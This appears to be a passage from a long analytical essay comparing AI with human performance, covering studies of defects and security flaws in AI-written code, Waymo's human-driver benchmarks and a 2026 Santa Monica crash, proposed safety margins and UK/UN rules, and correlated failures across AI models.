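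Improta and colleagues then tested Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released in May 2026, on 600 tasks where at least two of the older models had made the same kind of mistake. Claude's functions were nearly as long as the human ones in Python and Java and about four-fifths as long in C, so the choice of unit matters much less. Static analysis reported 933 defects in Claude's code and 947 in the human code. This is the best evidence so far that a 2026 model is about level with human programmers on defects that static analysis can detect.

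The same model did worse on security. About 30% of its functions had a security finding, against 23% of the human ones. The clear difference was mostly in Python, where the figures were 28% and 15.5%. The most severe findings appeared in 15 of Claude's Python functions (7.5%) and 3 of the human ones (1.5%). The two were about equal on severe findings in Java and C.

The choice of tasks probably exaggerates this gap. The researchers picked tasks on which older models had failed, and Claude repeated the same kind of fault on 63% of them. The results show that this weakness persists in newer models, but they don't measure how large it is in everyday programming.

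Surikov tested four Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5) on 26 Python prompts that target well-known security flaws, running each prompt repeatedly and checking the code with two scanners. The share of first drafts that passed both scanners was 54% for Opus 4.8, 47% for Sonnet 4.6, 35% for Sonnet 5 and 31% for Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 5 did worse than the older Sonnet 4.6, so newer models do not always write safer code.

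A second program then reviewed each draft and sent its findings back to the model for repair. When the model also received the scanners' findings, between 65% and 75% of the repaired programs were clean, but 15% to 22% of repairs introduced a kind of problem that the first draft didn't have. Repeated runs of the same prompt received different verdicts about a fifth of the time, so a single run is weak evidence about a model. Nobody asked people to write code for these 26 prompts, and a hurried programmer might have made the same mistakes on many of them.

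### AI-written code in real projects

Laboratory tests measure the code a model produces, but users run the code that developers keep. Mao and colleagues studied AI-written code that developers had kept in public projects up to the end of 2025. They searched for comments crediting an AI tool, such as "generated by ChatGPT", and identified the function or file each comment referred to. They checked 100 of these functions by hand, and 87 appeared to be AI-written.

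They then matched 36,855 pieces of AI code, mostly functions, with human code of similar length, in the same language and from the same project. They took the human code from before the first AI contribution they could identify in each project, to avoid including unmarked AI code. This is the closest that research on code has come to comparing a robotaxi with human drivers on the same streets.

CodeQL, a static-analysis tool, raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of AI code, 26% fewer than the 13.56 per thousand lines of human code. Much of the difference matters little, because about half of the alerts in each group concerned unused code. If those shares apply to all the alerts, excluding unused code reduces the difference to roughly 16%. The rates of high-risk alerts were almost identical, at 0.514 and 0.52 per thousand lines.

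The results by language contradict those of the laboratory study, where the models generally had more severe security findings than people in Python and Java and fewer in C. In real projects, AI code had fewer high-risk alerts than human code in Python and Java and more in C. The two teams used different tools and units, and developers may have repaired the worst AI code before saving it. The real projects are the better guide to software that people actually run, but neither study gives much reason to trust a single ranking for each language.

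Mao and colleagues did not identify the model versions, but most of the comments credited ChatGPT. Much of the code was therefore probably copied from a chat window rather than written by the agents that have since become common. Developers who credit an AI tool in a comment may also be unusually careful, or may credit it only when it wrote something substantial.

Over both 30 and 90 days, developers changed the AI code more often than the matched human code, and they were slightly more likely to follow it with a commit labelled as a fix. They may have been correcting mistakes or adding to new features. A count of alerts on the day the code is added does not include this later work.

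### How long AI-introduced problems last

Liu and colleagues followed AI code for longer. They collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 public projects, each with an explicit record that GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin was involved. They ran analysis tools on the code before and after each commit to separate new problems from old ones, then checked whether each new problem remained in the latest version of the project.

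The share of commits that introduced at least one problem ranged from 7.5% for Copilot to 14.8% for Gemini. About 89% of the 484,366 problems were code smells, which make code harder to maintain without necessarily breaking it. Another 6% could make a program fail, and 5% concerned security. Most of the problems that could cause a failure were references to something that didn't exist. In one case, Devin wrote code that passed on a value it had never defined, which would crash the program whenever that code ran. A maintainer removed the error after 42 days.

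Liu and colleagues found that 22.7% of the problems they could track in AI-written code were still there in the latest version. The study has no matching figure for human-written code, so it doesn't show whether human programmers do better or worse. The researchers decided against a human comparison because developers often use AI without leaving a trace, and a supposedly human group would contain an unknown amount of AI code. The study also counts a problem as gone if someone deletes the whole file, and manual checks found the tracking correct about 85% of the time.

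The AI commits also repaired existing problems. They removed about 7,000 more code smells than they added, but added roughly one and a half times as many security problems as they fixed. Liu and colleagues grouped together all versions of each tool from a period of more than two years, so a rate for "Claude" combines models of very different ability.

### Errors caught before anyone saves the code

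These projects record only what developers saved. In *Between the Commits*, Leith (2026) looked at an earlier stage, using the full history of a 21,000-line tool for analysing Apple software. Claude Sonnet wrote all its code and tests over several weeks, following 678 instructions from a person.

The session logs contain every test run, so Leith could search for a failed run followed by an edit and then a successful run. In some of these sequences, Claude had broken its own code on purpose to check that the test would fail. An AI model separated these cases from real mistakes, and a person checked every case it classed as a mistake and corrected two.

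Logs survived for 105 occasions when Claude wrote code. On 15 of them (14.3%), the tests exposed a real error before the code was saved. Eight errors were in the tests themselves, three came from failing to update tests after a correct change, and four (3.8%) were in the program's logic. With only four cases, the underlying rate of these logic errors for this project could be from about 1% to 9%.

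The 3.8% covers only errors that Claude's own tests caught, not any they missed. It also has no human equivalent, because programmers constantly make mistakes and fix them before saving their work, and ordinary project records don't show this. A study could get a comparable figure by recording programmers' screens and test runs, but Leith knew of no such study. Published human defect rates aren't comparable because they count errors that programmers didn't catch while working.

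### Reverts, bug origins and release failures

Public project histories record some later failures, because a developer who decides that a change was a mistake can revert it, restoring the earlier code. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) compared how often AI and human commits were reverted. Commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a revert rate of 1.1%, 32% below the human rate. Commits by OpenHands, an open-source agent, had a revert rate of 1.38%, 34% above the human rate.

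Those percentages imply human revert rates of about 1.6% in one comparison and 1.0% in the other. The human rates therefore differed between the two sets of projects by more than the agents' rates differed from the human ones, so a revert rate means little without a human figure from the same projects. Revert rates also leave out many bugs, because developers often fix a bug with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and they can't revert a change if they haven't noticed the bug.

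In the same study, 55.4% of Claude Code's commits had messages containing words associated with bug fixing, a share about a third higher than for human commits. This doesn't show that Claude Code creates more bugs, because developers may give it more bugs to fix, or it may describe its changes differently.

Another method, the SZZ algorithm, finds the earlier commit that last touched the lines a bug fix changed and treats that commit as the origin of the bug. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) applied the algorithm to pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. The share of agents' pull requests linked to later bugs fell from quarter to quarter.

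The fall in bug rates could come from better models, but it could also come from people having had less time to find bugs in recent code. Last month's code therefore looks cleaner than last year's even when quality hasn't changed. A fair comparison would count the bugs found in each quarter's code over the same number of months after it was written.

There is even less evidence from inside companies. Google and other firms announce how much of their code AI writes, but no company appears to have published release failures or production incidents separately for AI-written and human-written changes. Companies have the records to attempt this, since they know which releases they had to withdraw and many now log when an agent made a change. But they generally lack a fair way to divide the blame when one person specified the work, an agent wrote it and another person approved it.

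### Where the comparison stands at the end of 2026

In real projects, AI-written code does better than human code on some measures of tidiness, with fewer alerts per line, fewer passwords and keys written into the code, and about half as much duplication. Researchers have directly compared only one recent model with people on ordinary defects, and it did about as well as they did. The clearest evidence against AI concerns security in Python, where Opus 4.8 still produced more flaws than people on tasks chosen to be difficult. There is no good comparison on the most important measure, whether the code does what its users need.

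The first premise is therefore much less well supported for code than for Waymo's cars. It may well be true of the best models on many tasks, but the studies that compare AI with people mostly count suspicious patterns in code. The studies closest to measuring real failures lack either a human figure for comparison or a fair way to match AI work with human work.

The crash studies measured outcomes that matter in themselves, such as injuries, using records that did not depend on anyone reading the car's software. Researchers also knew who was driving and could adjust for the streets. One planned study would give code comparisons some of these advantages. *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) proposes to take bug reports and other requests that people resolved before 2021, restore each project to its state before the change, and have AI agents do the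 same job. Because of the date, people almost certainly wrote the original solutions, and both versions start from the same code.

Even so, Coppola and colleagues plan to compare the results by static analysis, which will show which version looks easier to maintain but not which fails more often. The human solutions are also public, so the models may have seen them in training. A study closer to the crash research would randomly assign new work to people and agents, release both kinds of change, and record failures for at least a year. That would be expensive, and developers would probably be using different models by the time the results were ready.

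## Which human sets the benchmark, and by how much it must be beaten

Waymo's crash figures compare its cars with everyone who drives in the same places. The second premise is that this is the right comparison. The choice matters because a self-driving car can be safer than one kind of human driver and less safe than another on the same road.

### Four human drivers

The average driver's crash rate is all human crashes in an area divided by all human miles driven there, so it includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Andrew Miller points out in *Better Than Whom?* (2026), published in his driving-automation newsletter Changing Lanes, that a machine can beat the average partly because the average contains the worst drivers. A machine that is always sober and awake has an advantage over that average even if it drives no better than a sober, alert person.

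Waymo's researchers built a stricter benchmark called NIEON, short for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. This computer model, fitted to data on human drivers, simulates how quickly a sober person who is already looking at the danger reacts, and how that person then brakes or swerves. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* that no such person exists, since every driver looks away at times. The model also has an advantage over people because it tries braking, swerving left and swerving right and keeps whichever worked best, while a real driver has to pick one.

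Before starting driverless service in a new area, Waymo tests its software and NIEON, a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, on the same set of emergencies, all caused by other road users. The software must do about as well as NIEON or better in each group of similar emergencies, but not in every emergency. *Collision avoidance effectiveness of an automated driving system using a human driver* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) compared the two in 16 conflicts from reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and removed 93% of the risk of serious injury, while NIEON prevented 10 and removed 84%, though 16 conflicts is a small sample.

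*The NIEON Driver Benchmark and the Two-Sided Coin for AV safety* (2022) supported the NIEON benchmark because it settles whether to compare self-driving cars with a tired, inexperienced driver or a rested professional. It also warned that beating NIEON is not enough, since a safe car must also avoid mistakes that people would rarely make.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a third benchmark, the "careful and competent" human driver, and new UN rules refer to a "competent and careful" one. The British standard already applies to human drivers by law, according to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*. The department's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) ranks this driver above the average one, because the average includes people who have the skills but don't always take care. When officials asked the public what such a driver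 does, people mentioned anticipating hazards and choosing a speed to suit the conditions. The standard therefore covers what a driver does before an emergency, which NIEON leaves out. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, is considering a more specific version based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

The fourth candidate is the professional driver. People judge a bus driver who hits a child near a school more severely than an ordinary motorist who does the same, and Miller argues that robotaxis should be judged like bus drivers because they carry paying passengers. He treats the careful and competent driver as a professional, but British law expects care and competence of everyone who drives.

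### The Santa Monica crash

At about 8:30 on the morning of January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to preliminary facts in the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left at a stop sign. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the street between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo braked but still hit her. She reported minor injuries and needed no ambulance.

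Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. In the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. A collision at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so if the model is right, the car's faster braking spared her a much harder impact.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks this is the wrong comparison. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026), he argues that a careful driver would have slowed before the girl came into view, because there were children, a crossing guard and a line of stopped vehicles nearby, and it is ordinary for a child to step out from between cars at school drop-off time. He told Axios' *Robot vs. human*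 (2026) that such a driver might have taken another street. He also observed that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

NIEON cannot be used to answer this objection because, as Scanlon and colleagues explain, the model gives the human the same behavior as the automated car before the conflict began. If Waymo's calculation followed that method, as Koopman assumes, the imaginary human was also approaching at 17 mph. The calculation shows that the car reacted better than a person would have from that speed, but not whether 17 mph was too fast.

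A rough calculation suggests that it was, by a small margin. Under steady braking, the distance a car covers is proportional to the fall in the square of its speed. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces that square by 17² − 6² = 253, and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A car that braked just as hard from the same point would therefore have stopped short of the girl if it had been going a little under 16 mph. A person would have started braking later, and so would have needed to approach even more slowly.

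FOX 2 Detroit's *Waymo vehicle hits child in Santa Monica* raised the question of whether the car broke a city rule that caps speed at 15 mph in school zones when children are present, but the NTSB's account places the crash about 40 feet beyond the end of the 15 mph zone, in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. Koopman wrote before these details came out, and they don't strongly support either side. The car was 8 mph below the limit, which could mean it was driving cautiously, but it had also just pulled away from a stop sign and may simply have been speeding up. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, asked Waymo to release the video.

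The four benchmarks give these verdicts on the crash:

| Benchmark | What that driver does | Verdict on the Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all drivers | Approaches at a typical speed, perhaps while distracted | Probably better |
| NIEON | Approaches at 17 mph, sees the girl at once, hits her at about 14 mph | Better |
| Careful and competent | Slows down before she appears | Worse, if that means below about 16 mph |
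| Professional | Slows down, or avoids the street at drop-off time | Worse, and less excusable |

Waymo has since produced a model that could in principle meet Koopman's objection. In June 2026 it introduced ReD, short for Reference Driver, which it said can represent a driver who anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict (Waymo, 2026). *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. The simulated driver keeps predicting where the other vehicle might go, and assumes that it will obey the rules of the road until there is evidence to the contrary. When events differ enough from its predictions, it drops its plan and picks a new one. The researchers set the model's parameters by hand to match human behaviour in two situations, a car ahead braking and an oncoming car crossing the centre line.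 The same settings reproduced human behaviour in a third, where a car failed to give way at a junction. None of the three involved a pedestrian, let alone a hidden one, so these tests don't show how fast ReD would have driven past the school.

NHTSA and the NTSB both took up the case. On January 28, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). It is mainly examining the question Koopman raised, whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. The NTSB had not named a probable cause by early September. NHTSA opened a separate inquiry in November into how 2,895 Waymo vehicles behaved around school buses (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

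### Objections to a stricter benchmark

Miller has a good deal of sympathy for the professional benchmark, but he raises four objections to it and answers each one.

He first objects that nobody has defined reasonable caution in advance. Two good drivers may pass the same school at different speeds, and people decide which of them was careless only after something goes wrong. If every crash proves that the car should have been going slower, any car that crashes is at fault. Miller agrees that the definition needs work but denies that hindsight explains the criticism in Santa Monica, where he says any experienced driver would have recognised the warning signs. He adds that pilots and doctors also answer to a standard of professional judgement, and reviews of their mistakes have not become arbitrary. The braking calculation gives the objection more force than Miller allows. Everyone can agree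 that a driver should slow down near a school, but the outcome here depended on a difference of one or two miles per hour, which is too small for a general standard of careful driving to settle.

He also worries that companies' explanations after each crash will become rules, and that those rules will become grounds for lawsuits. Companies might then keep their cars off any difficult street. Miller finds this worry harder to dismiss, and wants regulators to say plainly that a crash in a complicated place does not by itself imply fault.

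A third complaint is that nobody asks human drivers for a full record of what they noticed and why they acted. Miller gives this little weight, because people can't supply such a record and a car can. He would require companies only to explain a crash afterwards, not to justify every decision in advance.

The last objection to a higher standard is that while a company works to meet it, people go on driving, some of them drunk or exhausted. Miller replies that the same reasoning would justify releasing any car that beats the average, however it behaved around children, and that few people would accept this. His reply shows that most people want more than the average, but people would still die during the wait. How many would die depends on what the standard requires. Teaching a robotaxi fleet to pass schools at 12 mph would hardly delay it, but requiring it to match an expert in every situation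 might keep it off the road for years.

His proposal follows this division. He wants fixed rules for places where the danger is obvious beforehand, such as school zones, construction sites and the streets around a stadium on match day. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what the car perceived and did, and regulators would promise not to treat every bad outcome as a fault.

### How large the margin must be

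A regulator could keep the average driver as the benchmark and require the machine to beat it by a wide margin. But RAND researchers found in a 2017 modelling study that releasing cars when they are only somewhat better than people would save more lives over thirty years than waiting for a 75% or 90% improvement, according to Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026).

Families for Safe Streets, an American group founded by people whose relatives died or suffered serious injuries in crashes, wants a much larger margin. Its Gain and Guard Rule, published in *Safety First, Always* in June 2026, sets two conditions for full commercial deployment. The "gain" is at least a ten-fold reduction in the rates of deaths, injuries and crashes compared with human driving, averaged by mileage over all the operational design domains in which regulators allow the cars to drive. The "guard" is that none of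 these rates may be higher than the human rate in any single domain. Cars that are not yet ten times safer could still run in supervised pilots, with two and four times safer as example thresholds.

Marco Conner, the group's policy counsel, argues in Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* that comparing driverless cars with the average driver is like judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no seat belt. He regards ten times as a minimum that should eventually rise to a hundred.

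Miller, who helped with the framework and endorses it, says the first part would only require Waymo not to get worse. Waymo's own figures support this only for serious-injury crashes, which are down by about a factor of twenty. A tenfold reduction means 90% fewer crashes, and Waymo has cut injury crashes by 82%, a factor of between five and six. The IIHS study found about a threefold cut in crashes serious enough to report. If each rate has to fall tenfold, as the wording suggests, the safest known fleet would still be in the pilot stage.

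Miller also criticises the careful and competent standard as too low, since human driving killed more than 40,000 Americans in 2023. But that total includes deaths caused by drunk and reckless drivers, so it is an argument against using the average driver as the benchmark. Far fewer people would die if everybody drove carefully and competently.

The second part of the rule exists because an average can conceal a dangerous place. Suppose that a fleet drives 98% of its miles on roads where it is twenty times safer than people, and 2% near schools, where it is twice as dangerous. If the human crash rate is the same in both places, the fleet's overall rate is

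0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 2 = 0.089

of the human rate. It is eleven times safer on average and passes the first part, while children near schools face double the risk. The guard would stop that fleet.

The guard is very hard to measure for deaths. At the IIHS rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271 million miles. If regulators divided those miles into ten equal domains, the expected number for human drivers would be 0.6 in each. Having no fatal crashes in a domain would therefore be weak evidence of safety, while a single one would make the domain look worse than human driving. Even a fleet ten times safer than human drivers in every domain would have about a 45% chance of at least one fatal crash, and so of failing the guard by bad luck. The same can happen with ordinary crashes in a small domain, as it did with Waymo's two crashes in Austin in the IIHS study.

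Miller adds that the test gets harder as the cars get safer. This is true if regulators want to know the exact death rate, but the mileage needed to show that a fleet is no worse than people depends mainly on the human rate, and a safer fleet is more likely to pass. The number of domains is a more serious difficulty, because every extra division by weather, district or time of day leaves fewer miles in each one.

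To fix the rule, Miller would judge each domain by events that are common enough to compare, such as injuries, crashes, insurance claims and traffic violations that hurt nobody. In the ten-domain example, human drivers would have about 100 injury crashes per domain, enough for a comparison. Miller would also have states agree beforehand on a shared list of domains and a minimum mileage for each. Violations fit the framework because it already calls for regulators to review, suspend and finally revoke a company's permission if its cars keep breaking the law, for example by passing stopped school buses.

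The repair makes the guard usable but weakens its guarantee. It assumes that a domain with few injuries also has few deaths, so it would miss a rare fault that kills people without causing many lesser crashes. Violations are also easier to count for robotaxis than for people, because the police rarely catch human drivers. Waymo says its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, but Koopman thinks the available data suggest they are perhaps ten times worse.

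### Where the British and UN rules stand

Britain has chosen to judge self-driving cars against a better-than-average human driver instead of setting a numerical margin. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, offered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, and anything safer than the average human driver. Everyone who responded wanted the cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but otherwise they disagreed. When a previous government proposed the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it.

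The 2024 Act aims to ensure that authorised cars are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that the roads are safer with them than without them. The second aim is close to what engineers call a positive risk balance. The two aims need separate benchmarks. Finding out whether robotaxis reduce deaths requires comparing them with the drivers they actually replace, including drunk ones. Whether a car drove acceptably past a school depends on what the people nearby are entitled to expect, and the existence of drunk drivers does not lower that standard.

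In June 2026 the Department for Transport published a draft that requires self-driving cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, although the Act would allow a higher standard. Industry had told the department that nobody has defined a higher standard, and officials feared that a stricter rule than the UN's would delay the cars. They also rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions, because Britain has no large fleets to measure, local police records are unreliable, and collision figures arrive too late to help decide whether to authorise a car.

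The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour. One is that cars should "predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively", which is Koopman's point about Santa Monica. Another is that they should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users, which resembles the guard but includes no calculation. Any human data used for comparison should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. The department assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will make the roads safer overall. This is plausible, but it depends on the list covering machine errors as well as human ones.

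The UK government's consultation closed on September 9 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The government expects the full framework by late 2027 (Beyond the Vote, 2026).

The UN rules are further along. On June 24, 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The text went to the UN Secretary-General on July 28, and countries have six months to block it, so it should take effect in early 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

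The regulation requires driverless systems to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but only "as a general concept". Britain's proposed explanation, in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), mentions two ways to apply the concept, a reference driver or a set of behaviours, and the manufacturer would explain its choice. Under the revised text in the same document, no single approach is presumed better. A manufacturer that chose a model like NIEON could count Santa Monica as a success, while one that chose Britain's behaviours would have to justify the car's speed of 17 mph.

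According to *Benchmarking Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Wang and Shum, 2026), existing reference models of a careful and competent driver follow fixed rules, handle only one to three road users and are inaccurate in some domains. A school street at 8:30 in the morning has many more road users than these models can handle.

### Which programmer to compare with

A robotaxi trip usually replaces one driven by a human. AI-generated code may replace code that an expert or a beginner would have written, or it may be code that no one would have written otherwise, so the choice of benchmark matters even more for code generators.

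In a hypothetical case, a yoga teacher who cannot program asks an AI agent for a web page where her students can book and pay for classes. The page works, and it saves the students' card numbers, properly encrypted, in a database that she now owns.

If the benchmark is what she would have written herself, the page passes easily, and it would pass under Ng's Waymo Rule. But she would never have written a page. She would have taken cash and kept a paper diary, which can't leak 300 card numbers. So even when she is the benchmark, the result depends on whether the page is compared with what she would have written or with what she would have done.

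If the benchmark is the average programmer, a reviewer might compare an AI-generated function that saves a card number with what a typical programmer would write for the same instruction. Both encrypt the number and pass their tests, so the reviewer rates them equal.

A team with tests and review would probably reject the page, even though no line of the agent's code is wrong. Someone would ask why the page stores card numbers at all, and the team would send students to a payment company's form instead.

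The function-by-function comparison, like NIEON, starts after the important decision. NIEON takes over a car that is already doing 17 mph, and in the study by Improta and colleagues, the models only had to fill in functions that people had already specified. That is a fair test of writing functions, but it doesn't show which functions an agent would choose to write, and agents now make many of those choices.

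The same study shows how much the choice of programmer can matter with real code. Claude Opus 4.8 was about level with the human code on ordinary defects and worse on security in Python. But the human functions were published code, which probably falls between an average programmer's first draft and a good team's finished work. Claude might have come out ahead on security too if it had been compared with first drafts, but it would probably have done worse than in the published figures if it had been compared with the work of a team that scans and reviews every change.

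A software company should compare reviewed AI code with reviewed human code, because its reviewers would check both. Comparing an agent's raw draft with a team's finished product makes the agent look worse than it would be in use. Comparing it with a tired colleague's raw draft ignores the checks that would have caught the colleague's mistakes.

The right benchmark depends largely on who would suffer from an error. If a yoga teacher asks an AI for a script to sort her own photographs, she can reasonably accept anything better than she could write herself, because only she loses if it fails. That benchmark is harder to justify for a page where her students enter their card numbers, because they have not agreed to a beginner's standard and most will assume that somebody competent built the page.

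## Identical errors and growing volume

The third premise, that a lower error rate means less total harm, can be false even when each machine error is no worse than a human one. The errors may all happen at once, or use of the machine may grow enough to offset its lower error rate.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many units fail together because they share a fault. People usually protect against a breakdown by keeping a spare, but a spare is useless if whatever broke the first unit also breaks the second. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because a single vibration affected all three parts of a system that its designers had tripled for safety.

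Human errors are mostly independent. One driver falling asleep doesn't make other drivers drowsy, although black ice or a misleading sign can catch many drivers on the same morning. But every car in a robotaxi fleet runs much the same software all the time, and many programmers now get their code from the same few models, so one flaw can cause the same error in many places.

Suppose that 1,000 firms each need a login page, and that a particular flaw would let an attacker in. If each firm's own programmer has a 2% chance of introducing this flaw, about 20 firms will have it. The number will almost always be between 7 and 33, and the chance that all 1,000 have it is practically zero.

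Now suppose that all the firms use one model, which has a 1% chance of writing the flaw into every firm's code and otherwise writes it into none. The expected number of flawed firms falls from 20 to 10, but the actual number is zero 99% of the time and 1,000 the other 1%.

Whether the firms are better off depends on how the harm grows with the number of firms affected. If each affected firm loses $1 million regardless of what happens to the others, the expected loss is $20 million with human programmers and $10 million with the model, so the third premise holds. A cautious person might still dislike the 1% chance of losing $1 billion, but an insurer rich enough to survive that loss would prefer the model.

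The result changes if the firms need the same people to repair the damage. Suppose that specialists can repair 50 firms a day, and that each firm loses $1 million for every day until its repair is finished. With human programmers, the specialists repair all 20 firms on the first day and the loss is still $20 million. If all 1,000 firms have the flaw, the last 50 wait until the twentieth day, and the total number of days lost is

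50 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 10,500

That is a 1% chance of losing $10.5 billion, or an expected loss of $105 million. The model makes half as many errors as the programmers but does about five times as much damage on average. To bring the expected loss back down to $20 million, the probability of the flaw would have to be about 0.19%, roughly a tenth of the human rate.

This can happen even if the flaw doesn't reach every firm. If there were a 2% chance that the model put it into half the firms' code, the expected number of flawed firms would again be 10, and the expected loss would be about $55 million. Besides sharing repair crews, firms can serve as backups for one another. When one bank's payments fail, its customers can use another bank's card, but they can't if every bank fails on the same afternoon.

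### What Knight and Leveson found

The example assumes that human programmers err independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption because N-version programming, a method of building reliable software, depended on it. In this method, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a thousand, and the failures are independent, at least two of them fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

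Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine wrote 27 programs without discussing the work with one another. Each program checked radar points against 15 mostly geometric conditions to determine whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used different tests for each program so that the same mistake would not be removed from all of them. Then they ran all the programs on one million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

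The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. To find out how often they should have failed together by chance, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate:

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

Here P₀ is the probability that no program fails on a given input, and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. If programs with these failure rates had failed independently, at least two would have failed on 127 of the million inputs, according to Shape of Code's blog post on the experiment, *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

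About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer checked for only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. The programs that failed together often came from different universities, so a shared teacher can't explain much of the overlap. Knight and Leveson thought some parts of a problem may be harder than others, and the students did name similar parts as difficult.

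Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of making inaccurate statements about it. They themselves concluded that the result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming might still work but would be less reliable than the theory predicted.

So human errors are not fully independent either, at least when people solve the same hard problem. The third premise depends on whether machines share their errors more than people do.

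### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the 1986 specification to AI agents using 23 models from several companies. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on the million inputs. The students' average in the table comes from adding up the failures Knight and Leveson list.

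| | Students, 1986 | AI agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per program | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The agents did better on every measure, including joint failures. The comparison somewhat favors them, because the human programmers were students and the specification has been public for decades, so the models may have seen it in training.

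However, the agents' programs were much more alike in how they failed. Ron and colleagues compared 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once. In 81 pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. That never happened among the students, since no two of their 21 failing programs failed the same number of times. Using agents from different companies helped little, as the failures still matched exactly in 87 of 158 pairs.

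Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. Two of the launch conditions depend on the smallest circle that contains three points. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is larger when the points form a long, flat triangle.

Ron and colleagues then combined the programs into every possible group of three and took majority votes. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131, which they consider strong evidence that the method is useful. But one very bad program, which any two good ones can outvote, caused more than half of all the single programs' failures. The worst groups still failed on 419 inputs, about as many as a typical program with the circle mistake, because voting did not remove that common error.

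### How often models make the same mistake

Outside this experiment, the largest measurements come from multiple-choice tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies.

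In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

Chance is a weak baseline for shared errors, because test writers make some wrong answers tempting, and people choose them too. Neither study compares the models with human test-takers. Together, the studies show that asking a second model is a weaker check than it seems, but they don't show that people would give the same wrong answers less often.

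Different AI code generators also seem to make many of the same errors. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared the programs three models wrote in response to identical requests for small automation tools. Every email program let an attacker insert instructions into a message template, and every program that watched a folder could be directed to files outside it. Only three flaws were unique to one model.

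Programs can also share a fault even when they fail different tests. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes solutions whose test failures looked independent, but when the researchers read the code, they found that many had the same underlying mistake. On one problem, a single small model wrote 11 of the 34 faulty solutions.

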